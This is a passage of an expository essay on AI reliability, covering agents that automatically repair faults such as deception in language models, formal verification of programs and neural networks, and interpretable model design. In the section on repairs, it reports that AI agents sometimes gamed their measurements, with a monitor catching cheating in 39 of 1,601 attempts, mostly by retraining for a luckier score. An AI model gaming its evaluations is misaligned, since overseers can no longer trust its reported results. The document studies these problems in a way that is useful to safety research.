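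This measured success on tests where the agents were trying to raise the score, though they never saw the questions. Chen and colleagues also used a test that the agents did not know about. On all ten faults, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on this test. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They did better on almost every comparison in conversations with an AI auditor, which invented new situations to bring out the fault. Agents that had only one test to improve on did not find repairs that generalised, which is further evidence that a repair made to a narrow specification fixes little beyond it.

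For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers, according to Anthropic. The comparison favours the agents because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing a result. Chen and colleagues accept both points and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

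Side effects were harder to measure. Chen and colleagues tested each repaired model's general ability with 300 questions on academic subjects, 200 mathematical word problems and 200 prompts with exact instructions to follow. They rejected a method if the repaired model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three tests fell entirely below the original model's. With so few questions, a method was rejected only if the score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points.

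The chosen methods all passed, but each of the ten models scored lower on following instructions afterwards. For five of the faults, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. After the repair for exploiting flawed goals, the mathematics score also fell by 10 points. No single drop was large enough to rule out chance, but if chance were the only cause and the tests were independent, all ten scores would fall only about one time in a thousand. Chen and colleagues say their check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged. Most of these methods probably don't meet the definition of repair used for the boiler alarm.

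Repairing one fault can also make another worse. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair all ten faults at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that significantly worsened one of the faults, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it better at recognising tests. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best solution, which used only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% on the audits. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%.

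The agents did this without having to diagnose which weights or features caused a model to deceive, or why. They needed a way to measure deception and enough attempts to reduce it. This is an advantage of trained networks, because nobody could repair XCON by making small random adjustments to its rules and keeping whatever scored best. But the repair is only as good as the measurements, and the agents sometimes tried to get around those. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, an agent had trained the same model again in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating.

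*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation will concentrate an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Chen and colleagues chose faults with objective tests partly to avoid this problem, but their check on side effects did not rule it out. An agent was not penalised for making a model 10 points worse at following instructions, so it had no reason to look for a repair that avoided this damage.

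## Verification: proofs about programs and about networks

Chen and colleagues could not rule out that their repairs had damaged the models, because they had tested only a few hundred of the questions users might ask. Ruling out a fault requires a proof. A table of eight cases was enough for the boiler alarm, but most programs and networks have too many cases to list, so engineers need methods that cover many cases at once.

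### Checking every order of events

A model checker is a program that checks whether every state another system can reach meets a requirement. It is especially useful for software that runs several processes at once, because such software may fail only when the processes' steps occur in a particular order.

Suppose a watcher process must respond whenever a count changes, and an updater process changes the count and then waits for the response:

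- W1: the watcher compares the count with the last value it saw.
- W2: if the two matched, the watcher goes to sleep until a signal wakes it.
- U1: the updater adds 1 to the count.
- U2: the updater sends a signal, which wakes the watcher if it is asleep and otherwise has no effect.

If each process keeps its own steps in order, the four steps can happen in six orders, and all but one of them work. The order that fails is W1, U1, U2, W2. The watcher sees no change, the count changes, the signal goes out while the watcher is still awake, and then the watcher falls asleep. Each process is now waiting for the other, a deadlock.

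An ordinary test finds this fault only if both of the updater's steps run in the instant between W1 and W2. A model checker tries every possible order of the steps, including that one.

Three processes with ten steps each can run in more than 5.5 trillion orders, but what a system does next depends only on its present state, so a model checker needs to visit each state only once. Each process can be at any of 11 points, which gives 1,331 combinations. But a single 32-bit number in the data can multiply the number of states by more than four billion. Engineers therefore check a simplified model, which might record only whether the number has changed. The result holds for the real software only if the simplification left out nothing that mattered.

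In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe how NASA researchers applied a model checker called SPIN to an early version of Remote Agent, the control system that later flew on Deep Space 1. The researchers translated part of the program by hand from LISP into SPIN's language, which took a lot of work. They found five errors in how processes interacted, and the developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them.

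The researchers had checked only part of Remote Agent's software, and the timing error in flight was a deadlock in a different part. It had the same form as one of the five errors SPIN had found, in which there was a gap between when a process checked for a change and when it went to sleep. The repair is to stop other processes from acting during that gap.

This is strong evidence that model checking can find faults that testing misses. It also shows that programmers can know about a type of fault in one part of a program and still leave it in others. Translating code by hand was laborious, which led to research on tools that fit better with programmers' normal work, including one for Java programs.

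### A proof about an operating system

A model checker has to visit every state, but people can sometimes prove a requirement without listing the states. Suppose an operating system lends blocks of memory to programs and must never lend one block to two programs at once. At the start no program has any blocks, so the requirement is met. If every operation preserves it, it is still met after any number of operations. Engineers call such a condition an invariant.

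The operation "lend a block" takes a block from a list of free ones. It preserves the requirement only if no block on that list already has an owner, so the proof needs this second condition and must show that every operation preserves both. Somebody has to understand why the program works to find the second condition, so an explicit design helps directly with verification here.

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and communication between programs. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2010), in *seL4*, report a proof that its code, written in the language C, always does what an abstract specification requires. They wrote the proof in Isabelle, a program that checks whether each step follows by the rules of logic. Nobody has to trust that a person read all of it carefully.

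According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covers 7,500 of the lines of C and is about 200,000 lines long, or roughly 27 lines of proof for each line of code. The project took about 25 person-years. About twelve went into verifying the kernel, and most of the rest went into tools and methods. Later projects can reuse the tools, but at twelve person-years for 7,500 lines, a million lines would still take about 1,600 person-years.

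In their proof, Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the machine were correct. They later removed the assumption about the compiler by proving that the compiled program matches the C code, as they explain in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. The seL4 project still runs tests, partly because the proof assumes that some of the code is correct.

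Proofs of this kind do seem to prevent faults. The seL4 website quotes researchers who tried to break C compilers by giving them random programs. They found bugs in the middle stages of every compiler they tested except CompCert, which has its own correctness proof, even though they spent about six years of processor time looking for them there.

seL4's designers planned the kernel so that they would be able to verify it. They kept it small, knew what each part was for and could write down the conditions that each part had to preserve. XCON's maintainers, who often had to guess the role of a rule, could not have started on such a proof without first working out what the rules were for.

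### Putting bounds on a network

Nobody supplies invariants for a trained network, but its arithmetic is exact, so a verifier can calculate limits on its output for a range of inputs at once.

The simplest method is interval bound propagation. The verifier starts with the lowest and highest value of each input and works forward through the layers. Suppose a unit computes $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 1$, and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The lowest possible result is −2, when $x_1$ is 0 and $x_2$ is 1, and the highest is 3, when $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0. If the unit then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, its output lies between 0 and 3. The verifier uses this range as the range of one input to the next layer.

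The final limits always contain every output the network can produce, so the requirement is proved if they satisfy it. But they may be much too wide. Suppose two identical units each compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for the same $x$ between 0 and 1, and an output unit subtracts one from the other. The true output is always 0. The method gives each unit the interval [0, 1] but does not track how the two are related, so it allows for one being 0 while the other is 1. Its limits for the output are therefore −1 and 1, and it cannot prove even that the output stays below 0.5.

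Splitting the input range tightens the limits. For $x$ between 0 and 0.5, each unit lies between 0 and 0.5, so their difference lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The same limits apply for $x$ between 0.5 and 1. With $n$ equal pieces, the limits are $\pm 1/n$, so proving that the output never exceeds 0.01 takes 100 pieces. That many are easy to check, but five inputs cut equally finely give ten billion. For a small colour photograph of 3,072 numbers, cutting each range once gives $2^{3072}$ pieces, a number with 925 digits.

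Better verifiers track how each unit depends on the input. In the example, both units equal $x$ throughout the range, so their difference is $x - x = 0$ and no splitting is needed. Such linear bounds lose accuracy only at a unit whose input $z$ can be negative or positive, because ReLU bends at 0. If $z$ lies between −1 and 1, the tightest straight line above ReLU is $(z+1)/2$, which allows an output of 0.5 at $z = 0$, where the true output is 0.

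The verifier can remove this error by handling the negative and positive cases separately, since ReLU is a straight line in each. Each split doubles the number of cases, so a network with 300 of these units could require $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. In practice, a verifier splits only where the limits are too loose and stops work on a case once it has proved the requirement there.

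This often works well, but no verifier is likely to be fast on every network. People can translate a logic puzzle into a ReLU network whose output reaches a certain value only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly tell whether any such puzzle has a solution, and nobody knows a method that can do that.

### The same kind of advice as a table and as networks

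Aircraft collision avoidance allows an unusually direct comparison between an explicit design and trained networks. ACAS X, a family of systems developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration, tells pilots or drones how to avoid another aircraft. Its designers wrote a decision model with probabilities for how the aircraft would move and penalties for collisions and unnecessary alerts. A computer then found the advice with the lowest expected penalty for each situation and stored the results in a large table.

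For example, suppose a collision costs 10,000 and an alert costs 1. If the chance of a collision is 1 in 1,000 without advice and 1 in 100,000 with it, staying silent has an expected cost of 10 and giving the advice has an expected cost of 1.1, so the table entry is the advice. (These are made-up numbers.)

In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues examined the version for large aircraft, which tells pilots to climb or descend. They used the equations of motion to work out where each piece of advice is safe, meaning that a pilot who follows it cannot come too close to the other aircraft. They proved these conditions correct with a theorem prover for continuous motion, so the result covers every position in a region, not just the points in a table. They then found situations in which the table's advice conflicted with these conditions.

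The table came from an exact theory, but some of its advice failed a reasonable safety condition. Its designers had minimised the average penalty, which can produce poor advice for some rare situations. A separate theory of how aircraft move, which did not depend on the designers' probabilities or penalties, exposed the problem.

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, advises turning left or right. Its table took up more than two gigabytes, so engineers trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in less than three megabytes. Each network takes in five numbers describing the two aircraft, has 300 ReLU units in six layers, and scores five possible pieces of advice. The system chooses the one with the lowest score.

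Katz and colleagues used these networks in 2017 to test Reluplex, one of the first verifiers that could handle networks of this size. They wrote ten requirements, including that the network must not advise that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved some requirements and found counterexamples to others. Its runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

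Verifiers have since improved a great deal. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 186 problems that combine these requirements and networks. With a limit of about two minutes per problem, three tools solved all 186, proving that the requirement held in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47. A counterexample does not always mean that the network gives dangerous advice, because some of the requirements concern only the scores.

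The results from Jeannin's group and the network researchers show that people can verify both the table and the networks, and that both can fail. We can't tell from them which gives safer advice, because the two lines of work covered different versions of the system and different requirements. The explicit decision model helped with the networks mainly by making clear what their inputs and outputs meant, which let people write sensible requirements. The networks still needed a separate proof because a trained network only approximates the table.

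The table has a clearer advantage in repair. An engineer who finds a bad entry can change it and affect only that situation and its close neighbours. A counterexample for a network consists of five exact input values at which the network fails, but the engineer can't tell from them which of about 13,000 weights to change, and changing any weight may alter the advice elsewhere.

### How far network verification has got

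The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 8 teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. A year later there were 11 teams and 24 sets. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, by finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are some of its results:

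| Networks | Weights | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic sign readers | 0.9–1.7 million | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| VGG16, an older image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |

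How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. The tool solved every problem for VGG16 but only 61.5% of those for the vision transformers, which have less than a thousandth as many weights. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, multiply activities by one another, which is harder to bound than applying ReLU. The choice of problems also affects these results. Some of the VGG16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, and the researchers who proposed the transformer problems had removed the easy ones.

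Most of the problems about images concern local robustness. The verifier has to prove that a network will give a photograph the same label however its pixels are changed, as long as no pixel changes by more than a set limit. For the vision transformers, the limit is one step on a 255-step brightness scale. Proving this for one photograph is a much weaker result than proving that the network recognises every cat.

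Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. On a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, one such network labelled 83.5% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% of the labels were both correct and robust to changes of two brightness steps. A network of the same design trained to withstand eight steps labelled 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove 35.5% of its labels correct and robust to changes of that size. Networks trained in the ordinary way label well over 90% of these photographs correctly, but with no guarantee of robustness.

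The verifiers themselves contain faults. One of the leading tools gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and another gave 58. A third tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the winner. The proposers had removed problems with known counterexamples, so this set is a poor test of whether such results are correct. The same tool gave ten wrong answers on other problems. Isabelle checks every step of the seL4 proof, but most network verifiers give only a verdict. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require proofs that another program can check.

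Existing methods are far from verifying current language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an attempt on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. The aim was to show that the model's predicted next token would stay the same if the numbers representing the text changed very slightly. At one size of change, the method certified this for 20 of 50 samples.

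Even this isn't a proof, because the method multiplies its estimated error by a safety factor chosen by testing. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples, but some of the certificates were incorrect, so the researchers raised the factor to 2. They then found no incorrect certificates in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but that doesn't guarantee there are none in untested cases. Each certificate also covers only one of the thousands of tokens a language model writes in a conversation.

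### Shorter proofs from better understanding

Researchers who work out how a network computes its answers can sometimes use that knowledge to prove something about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, then tried to prove how accurate each network was over all possible inputs, not just those near one example.

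There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. This gives the exact accuracy, an average of 99.92%, but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. Trying every input soon becomes impossible as sequences get longer.

When Gross and colleagues looked inside the networks, they found a simple method. A transformer gives each number in its input some share of its attention. These networks gave any number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, with hardly any effect from the order of the numbers, and then copied whatever they attended to. For example, if the input is 50, 47, 47 and 47, the 50 gets $3.44^3$, or about 41, times as much attention as each 47, which is 93% of the total.

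This suggests a shorter proof. A computer can consider only the sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) instead of trying every sequence. If the network handles the worst of these correctly, it also handles the mixtures between them. This proof takes about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly four million times fewer than trying every sequence, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. Proofs that rely on more of the explanation take about $2^{21}$ operations but guarantee only about 70%.

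Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, and explanations that matched the network more closely gave stronger guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method as a test of explanations, because a vague or mistaken explanation will not produce a short proof with a strong guarantee.

This is some of the best evidence available on whether theory helps with verification. The networks were identical in design, and the computer could run all of them without any explanation. The explanation added a way to cover many inputs at once, much as an invariant does for a program. It came from studying a finished network, so an engineer may not have to start from a theory to benefit from one.

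The main obstacle is the part of a network that the explanation leaves out. Suppose the correct answer leads its nearest rival by 5 points, and 100 unexplained effects each raise or lower that lead by 0.1. If their signs are random, they usually add up to about 1 point, and the network is almost always right. But a proof has to allow for all 100 reducing the lead, by 10 points in total, so it can't guarantee the correct answer. In larger networks, these worst cases build up from one part to the next.

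### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. Its researchers accept an estimate instead of a proof. In the last example, they would treat the 100 unexplained effects as random unless they had a reason not to, and conclude that the network is very probably right.

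Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets a more specific goal, which is to learn more about a network's outputs from its weights than random tests would reveal with the same amount of computation. This would be useful for rare events. If a model does something disastrous in one conversation in ten million, a million random tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. But suppose an engineer knows that three parts of a network must all fail before it does harm, and that each fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the engineer can calculate that all three will fail together on one input in a billion, without ever seeing it happen.

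Such an estimate is weak because it assumes that the three parts fail independently. If the same unusual input makes all three fail, harm could occur on nearly one input in 1,000. An estimate can overlook this possibility, which a proof would have to allow for. ARC's plan therefore calls for estimates that remain accurate even when training has worked against them.

ARC's researchers conjecture that for anything people can estimate by sampling, some method that uses the network's structure will do at least as well. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026) provides some support by giving a way to estimate the average error of certain wide networks without running them on samples, substantially more efficiently than sampling does. But these networks were untrained, with random weights. Training creates structure that makes independence doubtful,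 so the result is not yet much evidence about language models.

### What a specification can express

All these methods need an exact requirement. *SPIN overview*, a set of university lecture slides, warns that "getting the properties right is as important as getting the system right." For aircraft, the requirement can be a minimum distance in feet. For seL4, it was a description in logic of what every operation should do. Requirements for language are much harder to state exactly.

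One of the competition's sentence classifiers, for example, is meant to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, so that a chatbot can answer truthfully. The researchers took such a question, generated variations on it with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each into a list of 30 numbers. They then found the smallest 30-dimensional box containing all the variations and required the classifier to give every point in it the same label.

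α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in 662. Neither number reveals how many questions the classifiers would get wrong. Some points in a box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may be a question that nobody could ask. A new way of asking whether the chatbot is a robot may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The box is an exact requirement, but it only approximates the meaning of the question.

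"Is honest" is even harder to specify. If it means that every answer is true, the specification must include the true answer to every question. If it means that the model says what it believes, the specification must define belief in terms of the network's internal activity, which nobody knows how to do. "Understands the request" is also hard to specify. If someone asks an agent to clear out old files, whether it should delete a two-year-old contract depends on what that person wants, which the request doesn't make clear.

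ARC's approach also faces this difficulty. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the plan requires a mathematically defined function that scores how good a model's outputs are, though the function can be too slow to use.

Explicitly designed systems have this problem too. Engineers could prove that MYCIN applied its rules correctly, but not that it chose the right drug, because specialists disagreed about which drug was right. Similarly, they could prove that an adviser built entirely from rules followed those rules, but not that its advice was honest.

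Engineers can specify what a system may access more easily than what it should say. One of the later seL4 proofs shows that the kernel enforces its rules about which programs may access what. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel enforces them on any program it runs, including a language model that nobody can verify. The kernel could prevent such a model from accessing a patient's records, but if the model had permission to read them, the proof would not cover whether it reported them accurately.

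## Networks designed from a theory or designed to be read

Most of the tools and proofs described so far start from a finished network, but designers can also act earlier. Engineers can use a theory of training to predict measurements, then check those predictions while the network is still learning. Designers can also derive a network's layers from a stated objective, or restrict the network to a form that people can read. Gradient descent still sets the weights, so people still have to work out what the network has learned.

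### How a training run should go

Nobody can predict the individual weights of a large network, but its overall error follows simple laws. For networks of one general design, the final loss, which is the error that training reduces, falls roughly as

$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-b},$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation and $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of computation removes. Engineers fit $a$ and $b$ to small runs. Suppose the loss is 0.8 above $L_\infty$ with one unit of computation and 0.4 above it with ten. The law then predicts 0.2 with a hundred. If the large run ends at 0.3, engineers should suspect damaged data, a badly chosen step size or a mistake in the code. They should also suspect the law, which is only a pattern in past runs. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write that no theory can yet reliably predict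 the exponent from the data and the design.

Engineers learn a network's final loss only after they have paid for the full training run. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) gave them a comparison they can make earlier. It showed that when small networks of different sizes are trained well, their whole loss curves have the same shape once rescaled. The rescaled curves differ by less than repeated runs of a single network do. When training settings are scaled badly, the curves stop matching, even if the final loss hardly changes.

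Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, used this as a diagnostic at the chip maker Cerebras. They divide the loss at each point by the final loss,

$$\ell(\hat t) = \frac{L(\hat t\,T)}{L(T)},$$

where $T$ is the number of training steps and $\hat t$ is the fraction completed. Networks of every size should follow the same curve if they get the same amount of text per weight, the same schedule of step sizes, and the same effective time over which the training method averages its updates. During a run nobody knows $L(T)$, so Bergsma and colleagues choose the value that best aligns the curve with a smaller network's between 25% and 50% of training.

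In one run of a network with 1.8 billion weights, the loss rose visibly only after 90% of training. Comparing the run with that of a 500-million-weight network showed that the problem had begun at about 60%. Without this comparison, the engineers might have blamed repetitive data late in training. Instead, they noticed that they had restarted the job on a new set of computers at about the 60% mark. They tried different batch sizes and found a numerical error in the code that calculates the loss, which occurred only at certain batch sizes. After they fixed the error and restarted from before the divergence, the run followed the expected curve closely.

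This is good evidence that a regularity in training can help with diagnosis, although it is a single case. The curve showed when the fault occurred, and experiments showed that the cause was in the training code rather than in anything the network had learned about the world.

A departure from the curve doesn't always mean a bug. Some small departures came from differences in how gradually the engineers raised the step size at the start. When trained on the most text per weight, larger networks improved more than expected on their training text but not on other text, which looks more like memorisation than a bug. The method can also miss an error that raises the loss by the same proportion throughout, say 5%, because dividing by the final loss would cancel it out. Only the scaling law for the final loss would reveal it.

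Beyond language models, *Abra* (2026) reports the same shared shape in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Their curves came together within the first 15% of training.

### The coordinate check

Maximal update parametrization, or μP, is a set of rules for adjusting a network's initial weights and step sizes to its width, the number of units in a layer. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) showed that these rules let engineers tune a small network and use the same settings for a large one. According to EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, settings found on a network with 40 million weights allowed a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion to perform about as well as one with 13 billion.

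The rules follow from how sums grow. A unit adds up one product for each of its $n$ inputs. The total grows as $\sqrt{n}$ if the products have random signs, and as $n$ if they all have the same sign. For 100 products of size 1, the total is about 10 with random signs and 100 with the same sign. For 10,000 products, the totals are about 100 and 10,000.

Initial weights are random, so dividing them by $\sqrt{n}$ keeps the totals steady. But training calculates updates from activity similar to what they will later multiply, so the resulting products tend to have the same sign and add up. With the usual training methods for language models, the step size for hidden layers therefore has to shrink in proportion to $1/n$.

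Microsoft's *Maximal Update Parametrization (μP) and Hyperparameter Transfer (μTransfer)* describes a test of whether programmers have applied the rules correctly, called the coordinate check. They train copies of the network at several widths for a few steps and record the average size of the activity in each layer,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i|.$$

The expected result is the same value at every width. EleutherAI added the corrections one at a time to a small language model, and the pattern showed what was still missing:

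| What is wrong | What the check shows |
|---|---|
| No corrections at all | Activity grows with width at every step |
| Initial weights corrected, but not step sizes | Hidden activity is steady at the start, then grows with width after each update |
| Hidden layers corrected, but not the output | Hidden activity is steady, but the output grows with width |
| Output divided by the square root of the change in width, not by the change itself | Output is steady at the start, then grows after a few steps |
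| Only the correction to attention missing | Almost no effect in ten steps |

This is close to the kind of diagnosis that advocates of explicit design hope for. Each correction has a purpose that implies a result engineers can check in minutes on a small network. But the last row shows that a network can pass these checks without one of the corrections, because that correction matters only later in training.

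The check can also raise a false alarm about a correct network, because the output and the scores that determine attention may shrink with width at the start of training, then level off within a few steps. Microsoft advises using a larger step size than in real training, so that any growth stands out.

Large initial weights can still hide the effect of the updates, so *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) measures the two separately. In one case, the ordinary check gave little warning of a change in behaviour that theory predicts at a width of about ten million. Researchers still rely on the check for new training methods, as *Activation-Keyed Momentum* (2026) does at widths from 128 to 2,048. A flat result shows that the network scales properly, but a network that had learned to flatter its users could also produce one.

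### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, studies models in which many different weights give the same behaviour. Its local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, measures how tightly the data constrain a network near its present weights. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. Apart from a slowly changing factor,

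$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

as $\varepsilon$ becomes small. With two weights and a loss of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the acceptable weights form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1. If the loss is only $w_1^2$, the second weight can take any value. The acceptable weights then form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda$ is ½. In simple cases like these, each weight that the data pin down adds ½ and each free weight adds nothing.

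In *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (2023), Lau and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ by sampling weights around the network's present weights $w^*$, with a preference for those that give a low loss:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\Big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\Big),$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. If random changes to the weights barely raise the loss, the estimate is low.

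A change in $\hat\lambda$ during training suggests that the network has reorganised. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), Hoogland and colleagues used such changes to divide the training of a small language model into stages. The model first learned which words tend to follow which, then common phrases, and later how to continue a repeated passage by copying from its earlier occurrence.

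Engineers can't easily use $\lambda$ for diagnosis because they have no correct value to compare it with. A network with $d$ weights would have $\lambda = d/2$ if the data determined every weight, but useful networks have much lower values, and engineers can't get the right figure for a particular large network from theory. They can use a sudden change in $\lambda$ to find which stage of training to examine, but the change could mean that the network has learned grammar or that it has learned to cheat.

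### The state of the theory in 2026

Simon and colleagues argue that these and other results are the beginnings of a "learning mechanics", a theory of training modelled on physics. One of their best examples is about sharpness, the greatest curvature of the loss at the current weights. When engineers train a typical network using all the data for each update, with a step size $\eta$, its sharpness rises to about $2/\eta$ and stays there.

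If the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}sw^2$, where $s$ is the curvature, one gradient descent step of size $\eta$ changes $w$ to $(1-\eta s)w$. With a step size of 0.1, a curvature of 21 multiplies $w$ by −1.1 at each step, so $w$ swings from side to side by growing amounts, while a curvature of 19 multiplies it by −0.9 and the swings die away. The boundary is therefore at 20. In real networks, the swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which keeps the sharpness near that boundary.

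But Simon and colleagues call the field's understanding "primitive" and write that theory plays little part in everyday practice. Even μP works better than its theory explains, because the theory is about infinitely wide networks. In *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, Poggio and Gabrieli (2026) compare AI to electricity between Volta in 1800 and Maxwell in 1864, when people could build useful electrical devices without a theory of them.

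Poggio and Gabrieli propose two principles. The first is that the functions worth learning consist of small parts, each of which depends on only a few others. They derive this from the requirement that a computer can calculate those functions efficiently. The second, which they admit is more conjectural, is that such functions also contain simple patterns that guide gradient descent to a solution. If they are right, the tasks contain readable parts, but a network may not use the same parts, as network CD shows.

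The emerging theory mostly describes averages over many weights and examples. Simon and colleagues accept that it will be too low-level to answer questions of meaning alone, but they hope it will support mechanistic interpretability by testing assumptions, such as that features are directions. Engineers can already use it to detect that a training run has gone wrong, but not to find out why a finished model gives a wrong date.

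### A transformer derived from an objective

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues tried to give every layer of a transformer a stated purpose. In *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), they introduced CRATE, whose layers are meant to lower

$$R^c(Z;U) + \lambda\lVert Z\rVert_0 - R(Z).$$

- $Z$ is the network's activity for all the patches of an image.
- $R(Z)$ is roughly the number of bits needed to record that activity to a set accuracy. The minus sign rewards activity that is spread out.
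- $R^c(Z;U)$ is the number of bits needed if each part of the activity is recorded within one of several groups of directions, $U$. A low value means that the activity is compact within these groups.
- $\lVert Z\rVert_0$ is the number of entries that are not zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters.

Each layer has an attention step, which approximates a step of gradient descent on $R^c$, and a second step that makes the activity sparser. Ordinary training on labelled images sets the directions in $U$. The designers therefore know why the layer performs these steps, but not what the directions represent.

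Yu and colleagues measured $R^c$ and the number of active entries in trained networks and found that both generally fell from layer to layer. Each layer has its own directions, so the measure changes along with the activity, and the decline may be weaker confirmation of the design than it seems.

In *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* (2024), Hu, Zou and Xu found a more serious problem. A simplification in the attention step can make the step raise $R^c$ instead of lowering it. For example, suppose the cost of a single number $z$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+z^2)$. Its slope is $z/(1+z^2)$, or approximately $z - z^3$. At $z = 0.5$ the approximate slope is 0.375, so a step of size 1 lowers $z$ to 0.125 and reduces the cost. If a programmer drops the leading $z$ and keeps only $-z^3$, the same step raises $z$ to 0.625 and increases the cost.

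The explicit derivation helped here because Hu and colleagues could compare the layer with the calculation it was supposed to perform. CRATE had classified images well despite the discrepancy, since training can produce weights that suit whatever the layer actually does. The objective may still capture something useful, because across many variants of the design it predicted a network's performance on new images better than several standard measures did.

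On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, a CRATE network with 22.8 million weights labelled 70.8% of images correctly, compared with 72.4% for an ordinary vision transformer with 22.1 million. A 2024 version, CRATE-α, reached 85.1% with a larger network, more training data and a revised sparsity step. CRATE therefore loses little accuracy, but it also makes diagnosis only slightly easier, because a layer that groups cats with dogs could lower the objective as much as one that separates them.

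### Additive models and the asthma rule

An additive model restricts what a system can learn so that people can see all of it:

$$f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \cdots$$

Each $f_i$ is learned from data and can be any curve. It depends on only one input, so a doctor can look at the curve for age and see exactly what age contributes to every prediction. Some versions add a few terms for pairs of inputs, which people can view as coloured grids.

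The best-known case for such models began in the 1990s, when Cooper and colleagues compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. According to the science magazine Nautilus, neural networks were the most accurate, but a system that produced readable rules had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they did better than other patients. A model that used the pattern to send them home could have killed some of them.

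Caruana, who had worked on the networks, reasoned that they must have learned the same pattern. The doctors used logistic regression instead, which gives each input one fixed weight. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with additive models and data on 14,199 patients. They scored each model by the chance that it would rank a patient who died above one who survived:

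| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Neural network, 1990s study | 0.86 |
| Logistic regression, 1990s study | 0.77 |
| Additive model with pairs, 2015 | 0.858 |
| Additive model, 2015 | 0.854 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined), 2015 | 0.846 |
| Logistic regression, 2015 | 0.843 |

The two studies' scores can't be used to conclude that the additive model had caught up with the neural network, because logistic regression also improved between the studies, from 0.77 to 0.843. Among the 2015 models, which can be compared fairly, the additive model did slightly better than the random forest, which is much harder to read.

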